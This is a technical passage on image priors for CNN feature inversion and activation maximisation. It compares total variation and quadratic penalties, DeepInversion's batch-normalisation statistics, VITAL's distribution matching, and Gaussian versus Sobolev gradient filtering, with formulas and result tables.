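| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.10 |

True total variation gives the edge and the ramp the same penalty, so it removes noise without blurring outlines. But it also penalises the lone pixel less than the softened one. With $\beta = 2$, the softened pixel has the lower penalty, and the ramp's penalty is a tenth of the edge's, so both the lone pixel and the edge get blurred.

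The lone pixel matters because strided and pooling layers sample their input at regular intervals, so the features can depend heavily on the image at some positions and only weakly in between. In an idealised case, the features fix the brightness of a few isolated pixels and the penalty determines the rest. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ then leaves "spikes" at the sampled positions. They give two reasons. Along a path between two samples, total variation depends only on the overall change in brightness, not on how abruptly it happens. In two dimensions, the penalty on an abrupt change is also proportional to the length of its boundary, so the penalty is lowest when each sample has the smallest possible boundary around it and the rest of the image is flat.

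Penalties with exponents below 1, called hyper-Laplacian priors, make the problem worse. They match the distribution of differences between neighbouring pixels in photographs better than total variation does, because photographs are mostly flat with a few abrupt edges. But an isolated spike is also an abrupt change in a flat region, so a penalty that matches photographs better can still give a worse reconstruction.

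Mahendran and Vedaldi compared exponents of 1, 1.5 and 2 when inverting AlexNet's relu3 layer, the output of the rectifier after the third convolution. Both 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but gave a blurrier image than 1. They chose 2, although they described the result as washed out in their 2015 paper.

In principle, spikes can remain even at $\beta = 2$. A cone of height 1 and radius $R$ around a fixed point has slope $1/R$ over an area of $\pi R^2$, so its penalty is $\pi R^{2-\beta}$. Below $\beta = 2$ a narrower cone has a smaller penalty, at $\beta = 2$ all cones have the same penalty, and above $\beta = 2$ a wider cone has a smaller penalty. *Asymptotic behavior of $\ell_p$-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same kind of penalty as a way to spread a few known labels across a large set of unlabelled data points.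 When the number of points grows without limit and the number of labels stays fixed, the solution is spiky for every exponent up to the dimension of the space and smooth from the dimension plus one. An image has two dimensions, so the solution would be spiky at $\beta = 2$ and the recommended exponent would be 3.

This limit is far from the case of a CNN, where sampled positions in the early layers are only a few pixels apart. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) examines how many labels the quadratic penalty needs to avoid spikes, treating the density of known points as the deciding factor. Another remedy is to penalise changes of slope instead of slopes. In *A bi-level view of inpainting*, Chen, Ranftl and Pock (2014) compressed pictures by storing a small fraction of the pixels and interpolating the rest. Biharmonic interpolation,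 which penalises curvature, improved significantly on the interpolation corresponding to $\beta = 2$ and recovered an image with very high quality from 5 per cent of its pixels.

### The quadratic case

With $\beta = 2$ the outer exponent is 1, and the formula reduces to the sum of squared neighbour differences. This is the ordinary quadratic smoothness penalty, not total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi call it the TV norm in the 2015 paper and correct the name in a footnote to the 2016 paper. Many later descriptions of their method still use the term "total variation", which wrongly suggests that the default setting preserves sharp edges.

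In a striped pattern much coarser than a pixel, the differences between neighbouring pixels grow in proportion to the pattern's spatial frequency $f$. The quadratic penalty squares these differences, so it weights the power of each pattern by about $f^2$. Since the power of photographs falls roughly as $1/f^2$, each pattern in a typical photograph contributes about equally to the total, whereas almost all of the penalty on static comes from high frequencies.

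The same penalty can also be derived from a statistical model. Suppose the strengths of the patterns are independent and normally distributed, with an average power of $1/f^2$. The negative logarithm of an image's probability is then, up to constants, the sum over all patterns of $f^2$ times the power. Random images drawn from this model look like clouds, with a realistic balance of coarse and fine patterns but no outlines. The blur at $\beta = 2$ arises because the penalty does not depend on how patterns of different frequencies line up to form an edge.

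### Minimising true total variation

Total variation with $\beta = 1$ is harder to minimise. Its derivative, as Baust and colleagues give it, is

$$-\operatorname{div}\left(\frac{\nabla x}{\|\nabla x\|}\right),$$

where $\nabla x$ is the slope of the image at each point and div, the divergence, measures how much a field of arrows spreads out from a point. Dividing the slope by its own length leaves only its direction, and a flat region has no direction. The formula then asks for zero divided by zero. The difficulty is serious because total variation favours images made of flat patches, so a search meets it exactly where the penalty is succeeding.

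In one dimension, plain descent on the penalty $|d|$ makes the difference $d$ oscillate around zero. The slope is 1 when $d$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, however small $d$ becomes, so a step of fixed size carries $d$ past zero and the next step carries it back. A common fix is to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator of the slope $d/|d|$, which makes the slope shrink as $d$ approaches zero. But a small $\epsilon$ requires small steps, and a large one makes the penalty behave like the quadratic one for small differences. Baust and colleagues mention primal-dual schemes as the more sophisticated alternative. With $\beta = 2$, the slope is proportional to the difference, so the problem does not arise.

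Nguyen and colleagues kept true total variation but took it out of the gradient. Each of their iterations has two parts. They first change the image $x$ to raise the neuron's activation. They then look for a nearby image $u$ with low total variation, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathrm{TV}(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u - x\|^2,$$

and pass $u$ on to the next iteration. To solve this problem they use split Bregman, an algorithm that gives the differences between pixels their own variables. It alternates between fitting the image to those variables, which is a smooth quadratic problem, and shrinking the variables towards zero, where small ones become exactly zero. It never divides by the slope. They run 100 of these inner iterations for every step on the activation.

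In this formula $\lambda$ weights closeness to $x$, so the image gets smoother as $\lambda$ decreases. The method is still explicit regularisation because, with plain gradient steps of size $\tau$, the alternation minimises the original energy plus total variation with weight $1/(\tau\lambda)$.

Nguyen and colleagues varied this weight during optimisation to produce one central object instead of many fragments. They had noticed that strong smoothing tends to give a single blurred object near the centre. They therefore raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.08 and then to 2 over three phases of 150 iterations, while lowering the step size from 11 to 6 and then to 1. By the formula above, this reduces the effective weight of the penalty about 180-fold. The early phases settle the layout and the later ones add detail. Two short final phases sharpen the centre and then even out the sharpness.

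Judging by eye, they found the split method slightly better than adding the penalty to the energy, and total variation alone as good as total variation combined with jitter. These comparisons suggest that spikes matter less for class neurons than for inversion, perhaps because a class score does not tie the image to target values at fixed positions. Without the schedule, the images still contained repeated pieces of objects, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, which a penalty on neighbouring pixels cannot detect.

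### The algorithm of Mahendran and Vedaldi

The 2016 paper uses one algorithm for both inversion and activation maximisation. It minimises

$$R_\alpha(x) + R_{\mathrm{TV}^{\beta}}(x) + C\,\ell(\Phi(x), \Phi_0),$$

where $R_\alpha$ combines the soft range penalty with the hard bound and $\ell$ is the data term. The weight $C$ multiplies the data term instead of the penalties, so a large $C$ means weak regularisation.

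Before weighting the terms, Mahendran and Vedaldi scale each one so that it is around 1 for a reasonable image. They divide the range penalty by the image area and by $B^{\alpha}$, with $B = 80$, and the difference penalty by the area and by $V^{\beta}$, where $V = B/6.5$ is a typical slope. The inversion energy already has this scale. For activation maximisation, activations vary too much between networks for a fixed constant to work, so they base the scale on the size of the neuron's receptive field and its largest activation on a set of ImageNet photographs.

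They report that this simple scaling makes a very significant difference, since without it they had to tune the parameters for each type of feature. The raw weights can be awkward. The 2015 paper uses $2.16 \times 10^8$ for the α-norm and 5 for the difference penalty. In the 2016 version, only $C$ changes from layer to layer.

If $g_t$ is the gradient of the whole energy at step $t$, each iteration computes, separately for every pixel value,

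$$G_t = 0.9\,G_{t-1} + g_t^2, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{1/\eta_0 + \sqrt{G_t}},$$

$$\mu_t = 0.9\,\mu_{t-1} - \eta_t g_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t + \mu_t).$$

$G_t$ measures how large the gradient has recently been, with older gradients counting less, and the step size $\eta_t$ shrinks where $G_t$ is large. The momentum $\mu_t$ carries 90 per cent of the previous movement into the next one. Finally, $\Pi$ projects the image back into the allowed range, which enforces the hard bound.

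These rules keep the search from making abrupt changes. If a pixel's gradient is large and constant, $G_t$ approaches $10g^2$, each new contribution to the momentum approaches 0.32 in size, and the pixel's value eventually changes by about 3 units per iteration. At that speed, a pixel needs about 50 iterations to go from zero to the bound of 160.

The initial step size $\eta_0$ also comes from the range penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi calculate that a step of $B^2/\alpha$ would reduce a pixel from $B$ to zero under that penalty alone, and they set $\eta_0$ to a hundredth of this, about 10.7. The calculation leaves out the division by image area, so anyone who implements the method from the formulas must rescale the gradient to match.

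They run 300 iterations. For inversion with jitter, they add another 50 without jitter and with a step size ten times smaller, which slightly lowers the error. They call 300 to 350 iterations a conservative choice. On an ordinary processor, the search takes a few seconds for early layers and a few minutes for deep ones, and back-propagation through the network takes nearly all of that time. They also tried L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the energy, and saw no significant benefit for inversion.

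Other researchers have used the same techniques outside photography. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) combines a bound on the squared norm with total variation and jitter to visualise networks that outline tumours in brain scans.

### How the best weight depends on the layer

In the 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs outside its training set. They kept the range penalty fixed and set the weight of the quadratic smoothness penalty to 0.5, 5 or 50. The error is the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs. In the table, conv1 is the first convolution, relu5 comes after the fifth convolution, and fc6 and fc8 are fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives the entire output of the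 previous layer. fc8 outputs the class scores.

| Layer | Error, weight 0.5 | Error, weight 5 | Error, weight 50 | Weight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| relu5 | 15.6% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 50 |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

Increasing the penalty's weight a hundredfold quadruples the error at conv1 but adds only 3.2 percentage points at fc8. The first layer preserves most of the fine detail in a photograph, so an image without this detail cannot match the photograph's features at that layer. The 1,000 class scores at fc8 leave far more of the image undetermined, so the penalty can make the image smooth without adding much error.

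At relu5, raising the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0.5 to 5 reduced the error. If both searches had found the lowest possible energy, a heavier penalty should not have reduced the error. The search with the weak penalty probably got stuck or ran out of steps, and the stronger one probably made the problem easier to optimise. Conv4 and two of the other rectifier layers show the same pattern.

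The feature error cannot be used to choose the weight, because it does not measure how natural the image looks. With a much weaker penalty, images reconstructed from the deep layers still matched the target features very accurately but barely resembled photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore chose the weights partly by eye, and at fc8 they chose the one that gave the most interpretable image, even though its error was the largest of the three.

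The 2016 paper repeated the experiment with $C$ set to 1, 20, 100 or 300. It divides the error by the size of the target features, so its percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. With a large enough $C$, the error stayed between 10 and 20 per cent at every layer. Stronger regularisation again harmed reconstructions from the early layers and had little or no effect on those from the deep ones. To check that the result did not depend on the starting point, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starts each. Except at $C = 1$, the standard deviation of the error was about 0.02 or less, so different reconstructions of the same photograph matched its features about equally well.

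They then asked whether an error of 10 or 20 per cent has little effect on the network. Their measure, classification consistency, is the share of reconstructions that AlexNet assigns to the same class as the original photograph. With a suitable $C$ for each layer, it stayed above 0.8 in most cases, even for reconstructions that look odd to a person. This is evidence that the match is accurate, but not that the images are natural. AlexNet is both the network they inverted and the one that classified the reconstructions, and a fooling image made of static could pass the same test.

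To assess naturalness, they compared how steeply pixel values change in each photograph and its reconstruction. In photographs, the slope at each pixel follows a roughly exponential distribution, with many gentle slopes and few steep ones. They made a histogram of slopes for each image and measured how much the two histograms overlapped. Weak regularisation gave the best overlap for early layers and strong regularisation for intermediate ones, while the setting made little difference for the deepest layers. This test is limited because the penalty acts directly on the slopes being measured.

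The most direct evidence comes from a small study with 13 people who did not know this line of research. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 25 photographs from four layers of AlexNet with no regularisation, weak regularisation ($C = 100$) and strong regularisation ($C = 1$). Each participant saw two versions of the same reconstruction and picked the one "whose content is more easily understood". Mahendran and Vedaldi discarded each person's first five votes. Participants preferred at least some regularisation at every layer, and clearly preferred strong regularisation for very deep layers. The study did not test how accurately the images represented the features.

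For AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi chose $C = 300$ up to relu3, 100 up to relu4, 20 up to relu5 and 1 for deeper layers. For the deeper VGG-VD-16, they kept $C = 300$ until the last convolution of the fourth block, then lowered it to 1 at the fully connected layers. The right setting therefore depends on how much detail a layer has discarded rather than on its position in the network.

Changing the weight from layer to layer makes the layers harder to compare. Mahendran and Vedaldi observe that reconstructions become fuzzier with depth and take this as a sign of what the layers discard. But the penalty also becomes up to 300 times stronger relative to the data term, and it blurs whatever the features do not determine. Separating the two effects would require comparing layers at the same weight as well as at each layer's best weight.

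When a penalty is simple, it is easier to reason about what it could have added to an image. Some inversions of deep layers contain large green areas, and Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that these come from the network, because the smoothness penalty treats all colour channels alike. In another experiment, they inverted only a central block of 5 by 5 feature positions. The penalties flattened every part of the image that did not affect those features, and the area left unflattened was sometimes much smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

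## Penalties that match the feature statistics of real images

A pixel penalty does not discourage the repeated ostrich heads because it compares only a few pixels at a time. The channels of a trained network respond to larger patterns. If a channel that detects eyes is active at a hundred positions, but a photograph usually activates it at two, the image is unlike a photograph, however smooth it is. Some researchers therefore penalise the difference between the activations that the generated image produces in the network and those that real images produce.

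### DeepInversion

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced a penalty of this kind and called the method DeepInversion. They needed synthetic images to train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" without access to the teacher's training photographs, and they found the information needed to make them in the teacher's batch normalisation layers.

A batch normalisation layer usually follows a convolution and keeps its outputs on a common scale. During training, the layer computes each channel's mean and variance over every position in every image of a batch of photographs, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these means and variances, because the finished network may have to classify one photograph at a time. The downloaded network includes both averages for every channel, along with the weights.

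For a batch of synthetic images $x$, let $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ list the channel means and variances at layer $l$, and let $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$ be the stored values. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{feat}}(x) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(x) - \bar\mu_l\| + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(x) - \bar\sigma_l^2\|,$$

and the whole energy is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \alpha_{\text{tv}} R_{\text{TV}}(x) + \alpha_{2} R_{2}(x) + \alpha_{\text{f}} R_{\text{feat}}(x).$$

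Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss for the chosen classes $y$, and $R_2$ penalises the norm of the image. What Yin and colleagues call total variation is the sum of the norms of four difference images, each made by subtracting the image from a copy shifted by one pixel. These norms square the differences before summing them, so the term behaves much like the quadratic penalty. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{tv}}$ to 0.0001 and $\alpha_{\text{f}}$ to 0.01, added jitter and random flips, and ran 20,000 steps on batches of 1,216 images.

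Their ablation used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained students only on synthetic images and tested them on real ones.

| Energy used to make the images | VGG-11 teaching VGG-11 | ResNet-34 teaching ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| With smoothness and norm penalties | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| With feature statistics as well | 84.2% | 91.4% |
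| Accuracy of the teacher | 92.3% | 95.4% |

The feature penalty accounts for most of the gain. Adding a term that favours images on which teacher and student disagree raised the two results to 90.8 and 93.3 per cent. However, student accuracy measures how useful the images are for training, not how well they show what a neuron detects.

Yin and colleagues used DeepInversion to generate images of ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50. Four other networks assigned 80 to 94 per cent of these images to the intended class, compared with 7 to 28 per cent for DeepDream, a 2015 method that uses the same energy without the feature term. DeepInversion therefore relies much less on noise that excites only one network. Its images also had a higher Inception Score, which measures how confidently a separate classifier labels the images and how varied the labels are. DeepInversion scored 60.6 and DeepDream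 6.2, while BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet itself, scored 178.

The penalty compares the statistics of a batch with those of the training set, so it can lead to unrealistic images when the batch is small. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 in half of all photographs and 2 in the other half, with a variance of 1 within each photograph. Across all photographs, its mean is 1 and its variance is 2, since the variance includes differences between photographs as well as variation within them. A batch containing both kinds of photograph can match these statistics, but a single image can match them only if it has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, which makes it unlike either kind.

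*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) measured the effect on a ResNet-50 by labelling DeepInversion's images with CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures to captions. CLIP assigned the intended class to 29.9 per cent of the images at a batch size of 64, but only 4.7 per cent at a batch size of 1.

### Networks without batch normalisation

AlexNet predates batch normalisation, so it has no stored statistics to match, and vision transformers generally lack them too. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) raises this objection to DeepInversion and uses random transformations of the image instead. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) adds that parties who train a network jointly may leave out batch normalisation layers to protect privacy.

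One can instead measure the statistics on real images, and Yin and colleagues found that a small number was enough on CIFAR-10. With the VGG-11 teacher, statistics from one photograph gave a student accuracy of 61.8 per cent, ten photographs gave 80.9 per cent and a hundred gave 83.6 per cent, close to the 84.4 per cent from the stored values. For medical scans, *InvCoSS* (2025) passes the whole training set through a trained transformer once and records the means and variances as targets.

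*MIMIC* (2025) applies the idea to models that process both images and text. It takes the statistics from photographs of the target concept or from images generated from a text prompt naming the concept. It reports no significant loss of quality with the generated images. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) omits the statistics and inverts vision transformers with a classification loss and total variation.

Batch normalisation layers store the statistics as part of the network under study. If a network has no such layers, someone has to choose the reference images, and a set that shows only the target concept carries much more specific information than an average over the whole training set.

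### How VITAL aligns distributions

VITAL uses reference images for every network and has no term that rewards high activation. For a class neuron, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into patches and keep the 50 that activate the neuron most, with at most one from each photograph. VITAL then searches for an image whose activations in each channel are distributed like those of the references, usually at five depths in the network.

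They match whole distributions because activations often do not follow a bell curve, so a mean and a variance describe them poorly. For example, a channel that is 10 at a tenth of its positions and 0 elsewhere has the same mean (1) and variance (9) as a channel that is 4 at half of its positions and −2 at the rest.

The method sorts a channel's activations from smallest to largest, does the same for every reference image, and averages the sorted lists of the references rank by rank. If $a_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest activation of the synthetic image, $r_k$ the average $k$-th smallest activation of the references, and $n$ the number of positions, the loss for the channel is

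$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(a_{(k)} - r_k\right)^2.$$

Each $r_k$ is the target for the position that currently holds the $k$-th smallest activation, so the gradient can pass back to the image as usual.

Take a channel with four positions and reference values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. An image with activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0 has a loss of 0.0025. If the image repeats the pattern that most strongly activates the channel everywhere, all four activations are 0.9 and the loss is about 0.45. Activation maximisation would give the second image a higher score.

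However, sorting discards position. Shuffling a channel's activations leaves its loss unchanged, and because the method sorts each channel separately, the loss for one layer doesn't require a channel that responds to eyes to be active in the same place as one that responds to heads. Deeper layers restore some of this information, because their neurons respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. Görgün and colleagues still report lost local detail and unrealistic structure, as in a Persian cat, and poor results for complex scenes such as an ambulance. In their conference slides, they add that spatial coherence suffers most for non-rigid objects.

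Small penalties on the image's total variation and norm, together with jitter, remove some of the remaining noise. Generating a class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) and one to three minutes for DeepInversion.

### Restricting the match to relevant features

The patches that excite an inner neuron also contain things that the neuron does not respond to. If a neuron detects animal ears and most of the animals stand on grass, simply matching the distributions would reproduce the grass.

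VITAL deals with this through layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the target neuron's activation among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. Repeating this layer by layer gives each earlier activation a relevance score. The search then matches the products of activation and relevance instead of the activations alone. A grass channel with no relevance to the ear neuron has a product of zero in the references, however active it is, so the loss does not favour images with grass.

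By default, Görgün and colleagues apply this weighting to inner neurons but not to class neurons. When they tried it on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and the image showed little besides the cap and its spore colour. They conclude that the network classifies agarics by these features alone. They describe the choice for class neurons as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret the image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning.

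### Results on five networks and two groups of people

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-base and two large vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet, with three images for each of the 1,000 classes. The table gives results for two of the networks. "Own label" is the share of images that the visualised network assigns to the right class, and "CLIP" is the share that CLIP assigns to the right class. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the images' features are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. The Fourier baseline is the method of Olah and colleagues.

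| Method | ResNet-50, own label | ResNet-50, FID | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L-32, own label | ViT-L-32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 242 | 17.5% | 100% | 38.5% |
| DeepInversion, batch of 64 | 100% | 36 | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

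The FID scores are weak evidence because they are computed from ResNet-50's own features, which VITAL matches directly. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is aligned with their objective, yet DeepInversion still does better on it. The CLIP scores are more informative because the search did not use CLIP, and VITAL leads on them by a wide margin for all five networks. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images but only 64.8 per cent of the real photographs. An image can therefore score well by being a typical example of its class, whether or not it shows what the network uses.

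Fourier and MACO score low on their own network even though both methods maximise the class neuron directly. This may be partly because the network received random crops averaging about a quarter of the image's size during the search, whereas the test apparently used the whole image.

The same doubt applies to a test on 90 inner neurons of ResNet-50, which compared each visualisation with the 50 photographs that excite the neuron most. A score of 0.5 means the visualisation and the photographs excite the neuron about equally. VITAL scored 0.56, Fourier 0.31 and MACO 0.26.

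In the main human study, 58 people rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image of an inner neuron matched patches that excite it, and described an image without knowing its class. VITAL did best on all three tasks. A language model compared the descriptions with the true class names, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. The description result is the most persuasive because participants had no hint. The ratings for inner neurons favour VITAL by design, since its loss matches the image to patches of the same kind.

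A second study, with 42 people, tested whether a visualisation helps someone predict how covering part of a photograph changes a neuron's activity. The differences were much smaller:

| Method | Correct, class neurons | Correct, inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

The percentages suggest that each person answered once per method for class neurons, in which case MACO's result amounts to three mistakes in 42 answers. The study covered only four class neurons and nine inner ones. Images that people recognise far more easily gave only a modest advantage in predicting what a neuron does.

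### Typical statistics or the neuron's own preference

Both methods regularise explicitly, but VITAL resembles feature inversion more than activation maximisation. Its target is an average of features from many images, without the features' positions.

DeepInversion and VITAL use information from the training data, which can add things to the image that do not affect the neuron. Suppose that a channel that detects clouds has no effect on a "balloon" neuron. The classification loss then does not depend on that channel, but DeepInversion's penalty is lowest when the channel has its usual mean and variance over the batch, so some images will contain clouds. Yin and colleagues report clouds around balloons and water around catamarans. They present such backgrounds as a sign of realism, and suggest that the simplified scenery reflects what the classifier has learned to keep. The penalty alone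 could also produce scenery, and their ablations do not test which explanation is right. One could test this by covering the clouds and checking whether the class score falls.

The evidence for VITAL is more direct. Görgün and colleagues contaminated each class's reference set with photographs from other classes. With 20 such photographs, the share of images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, while ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9 per cent to the intended class. They take this as evidence of robustness, since the images remained more stable than those of earlier methods. But it also means the reference photographs can change the picture considerably without changing the network's classification.

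Görgün and colleagues criticise trained generators for adding their own details. The same criticism applies to reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues' best answer to it is relevance weighting, which removes features that do not affect the neuron, as the agaric example shows. However, the weighting is only as reliable as the attribution method, and their main results for class neurons do not use it.

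*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* objects to hand-designed priors because the resulting image reflects the prior as well as the neuron. Maximising an activation $s(x)$ minus a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$, where the penalty stands in for the distribution of natural images. The paper counts VITAL among the methods that maximise an activation, but VITAL has no term $s(x)$. The objection applies more strongly to VITAL because the neuron affects the image only through the choice of references and the relevance scores.

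The paper's alternative uses a diffusion model to sample natural-looking images in proportion to how strongly they excite the neuron. Its experiments include MACO but not VITAL. The paper acknowledges that a preference for natural images may hide "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". VITAL has the same limitation, because its targets come from photographs. If a neuron responds most strongly to something that no training photograph contains, activation maximisation might find it, but VITAL's loss would steer the search away from it.

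A close match in one network also does not guarantee a realistic image. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trained an image generator to match the feature distribution of real photographs in DINOv2, a widely used vision network. The distance fell to 1.01, compared with 1.00 for real photographs. A generated lizard was indistinguishable from a photograph, but a typewriter still had obvious artefacts. The paper addresses this by matching features in several networks at once. In a visualisation, this would also introduce the biases of those networks into the image.

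## Smoothing the image or smoothing the gradient

A smoothing filter applied at each gradient step can replace a penalty on pixel differences without adding a term to the energy. The filter acts as an explicit penalty if it smooths the image, and as a change of metric if it smooths only the gradient.

### The three schemes

Write $G_\sigma *$ for convolution with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $D$ for the data term. Image filtering takes the step

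$$x_{t+1} = G_\sigma * \big(x_t - \tau \nabla D(x_t)\big),$$

and update filtering takes the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tau\, G_\sigma * \nabla D(x_t).$$

Baust and colleagues borrow both from image registration, where the names are "elastic" and "fluid". An elastic scheme smooths the warp itself, while a fluid one smooths only its velocity. They also combine the two, with one filter $K_e$ for the image and another filter $K_f$ for the gradient:

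$$x_{t+1} = K_e * \big(x_t - \tau K_f * \nabla D(x_t)\big).$$

The schemes drift apart over many steps. Let $g_i = \nabla D(x_i)$. After $n$ steps of update filtering the image is

$$x_n = x_0 - \tau\, G_\sigma * \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} g_i,$$

so each gradient passes through the filter once and the starting image never does. Image filtering gives

$$x_n = G_{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} * x_0 - \tau \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} G_{\sqrt{n-i}\;\sigma} * g_i.$$

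Here the latest gradient passes through the filter once, while the first gradient and the starting noise pass through it $n$ times. In the combined scheme, gradient $g_i$ passes $n-i$ times through $K_e$ and once through $K_f$.

The square roots appear because variances add when one Gaussian is convolved with another, so $n$ passes of width $\sigma$ equal a single pass of width $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. Baust and colleagues write $n\sigma$, wrongly assuming that two passes double the width. With $\sigma = 1$, the 160 steps they run on VGG19, a 19-layer CNN, add up to a blur of about 12.6 pixels, not 160 pixels, which would leave almost nothing of a 224-pixel image. They are right that the smoothing is exponential, because each pass multiplies the strength of a given striped pattern by the same factor.

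Suppose the gradient is the same at every step and contains two patterns of equal strength, one repeating every 4 pixels and the other every 64. After 160 steps with $\sigma = 1$, the fine pattern is 29 per cent as strong as the coarse one if each update is filtered, but only 0.4 per cent as strong if the image is filtered. With image filtering, the fine pattern stops growing after a few steps, when the blur removes as much as the gradient adds, while the coarse pattern is still growing at step 160.

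### Deriving the Sobolev filter

A Gaussian filter removes so much fine detail that edges disappear along with the noise. Baust and colleagues propose a gentler filter, which they derive by changing the inner product that defines the gradient.

When the image moves in a direction $v$, the data term changes at a certain rate. The ordinary gradient $\nabla D$ is the image whose inner product with $v$ gives this rate, whatever $v$ is. The usual inner product multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results, so it takes no account of smoothness. The inner product of the Sobolev space $H^1$ also compares slopes:

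$$\langle v, w\rangle_{H^1} = \langle v, w\rangle + \gamma\,\langle \nabla v, \nabla w\rangle.$$

The Sobolev gradient $s$ has to give the same rates under the new product, so for every $v$

$$\langle s, v\rangle + \gamma\,\langle \nabla s, \nabla v\rangle = \langle \nabla D, v\rangle.$$

If the slope is zero at the image border, integration by parts turns $\langle \nabla s, \nabla v\rangle$ into $-\langle \Delta s, v\rangle$. The Laplacian $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives, which on a pixel grid means the four neighbours of a pixel minus four times the pixel itself. The equation then reads $\langle s - \gamma\Delta s - \nabla D,\, v\rangle = 0$. It can hold for every $v$ only if the left-hand image is zero, so

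$$s = (\mathrm{Id} - \gamma\Delta)^{-1}\,\nabla D,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves an image unchanged. The operator does not depend on $x$, so one can compute it in advance as a small convolution filter. Baust and colleagues do this by applying it to an image that is black except for a single pixel. *Sobolev gradients and image interpolation* (2011) arrives at the same operator and describes it as preconditioning.

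For stripes with frequency $\omega$, in radians per pixel, the Gaussian multiplies the strength by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$ and the Sobolev filter multiplies it by $1/(1+\gamma\omega^2)$. The two factors agree for coarse patterns when $\gamma = \sigma^2/2$, so comparing $\sigma = 1$ with $\gamma = 0.5$ is fair. The last column replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring pixels, as an implementation on a pixel grid does.

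| Vertical stripes repeat every | Gaussian keeps | Sobolev keeps | Sobolev on a pixel grid keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 76% | 77% |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 45% | 50% |
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | 17% | 33% |

The Sobolev filter keeps at least 20 times as much of the highest horizontal frequency as the Gaussian does, so edges stay sharper but more of the noise gets through.

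### The same filter as a penalty

Now apply the Sobolev filter to the image. Let $y = x_t - \tau\nabla D(x_t)$ be the image after an ordinary gradient step. A proximal step replaces $y$ with a nearby image that has a lower penalty, as in the split method for total variation. For the quadratic smoothness penalty, the step solves

$$\min_x \; \tfrac12\|x - y\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla x\|^2.$$

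Setting the derivative to zero gives $x - y - \gamma\Delta x = 0$, and so $x = (\mathrm{Id} - \gamma\Delta)^{-1}y$. Sobolev filtering of the image is therefore exactly the proximal step. When the iteration comes to rest, $x$ satisfies

$$\nabla D(x) - \frac{\gamma}{\tau}\,\Delta x = 0,$$

which is the condition for a stationary point of $D(x) + \frac{\gamma}{2\tau}\|\nabla x\|^2$. Update filtering with the same filter, which is invertible, keeps the stationary points of $D$ alone. Baust and colleagues' summary table lists Sobolev filtering of the gradient as explicit and Sobolev filtering of the image as implicit, contrary to both this calculation and their own text.

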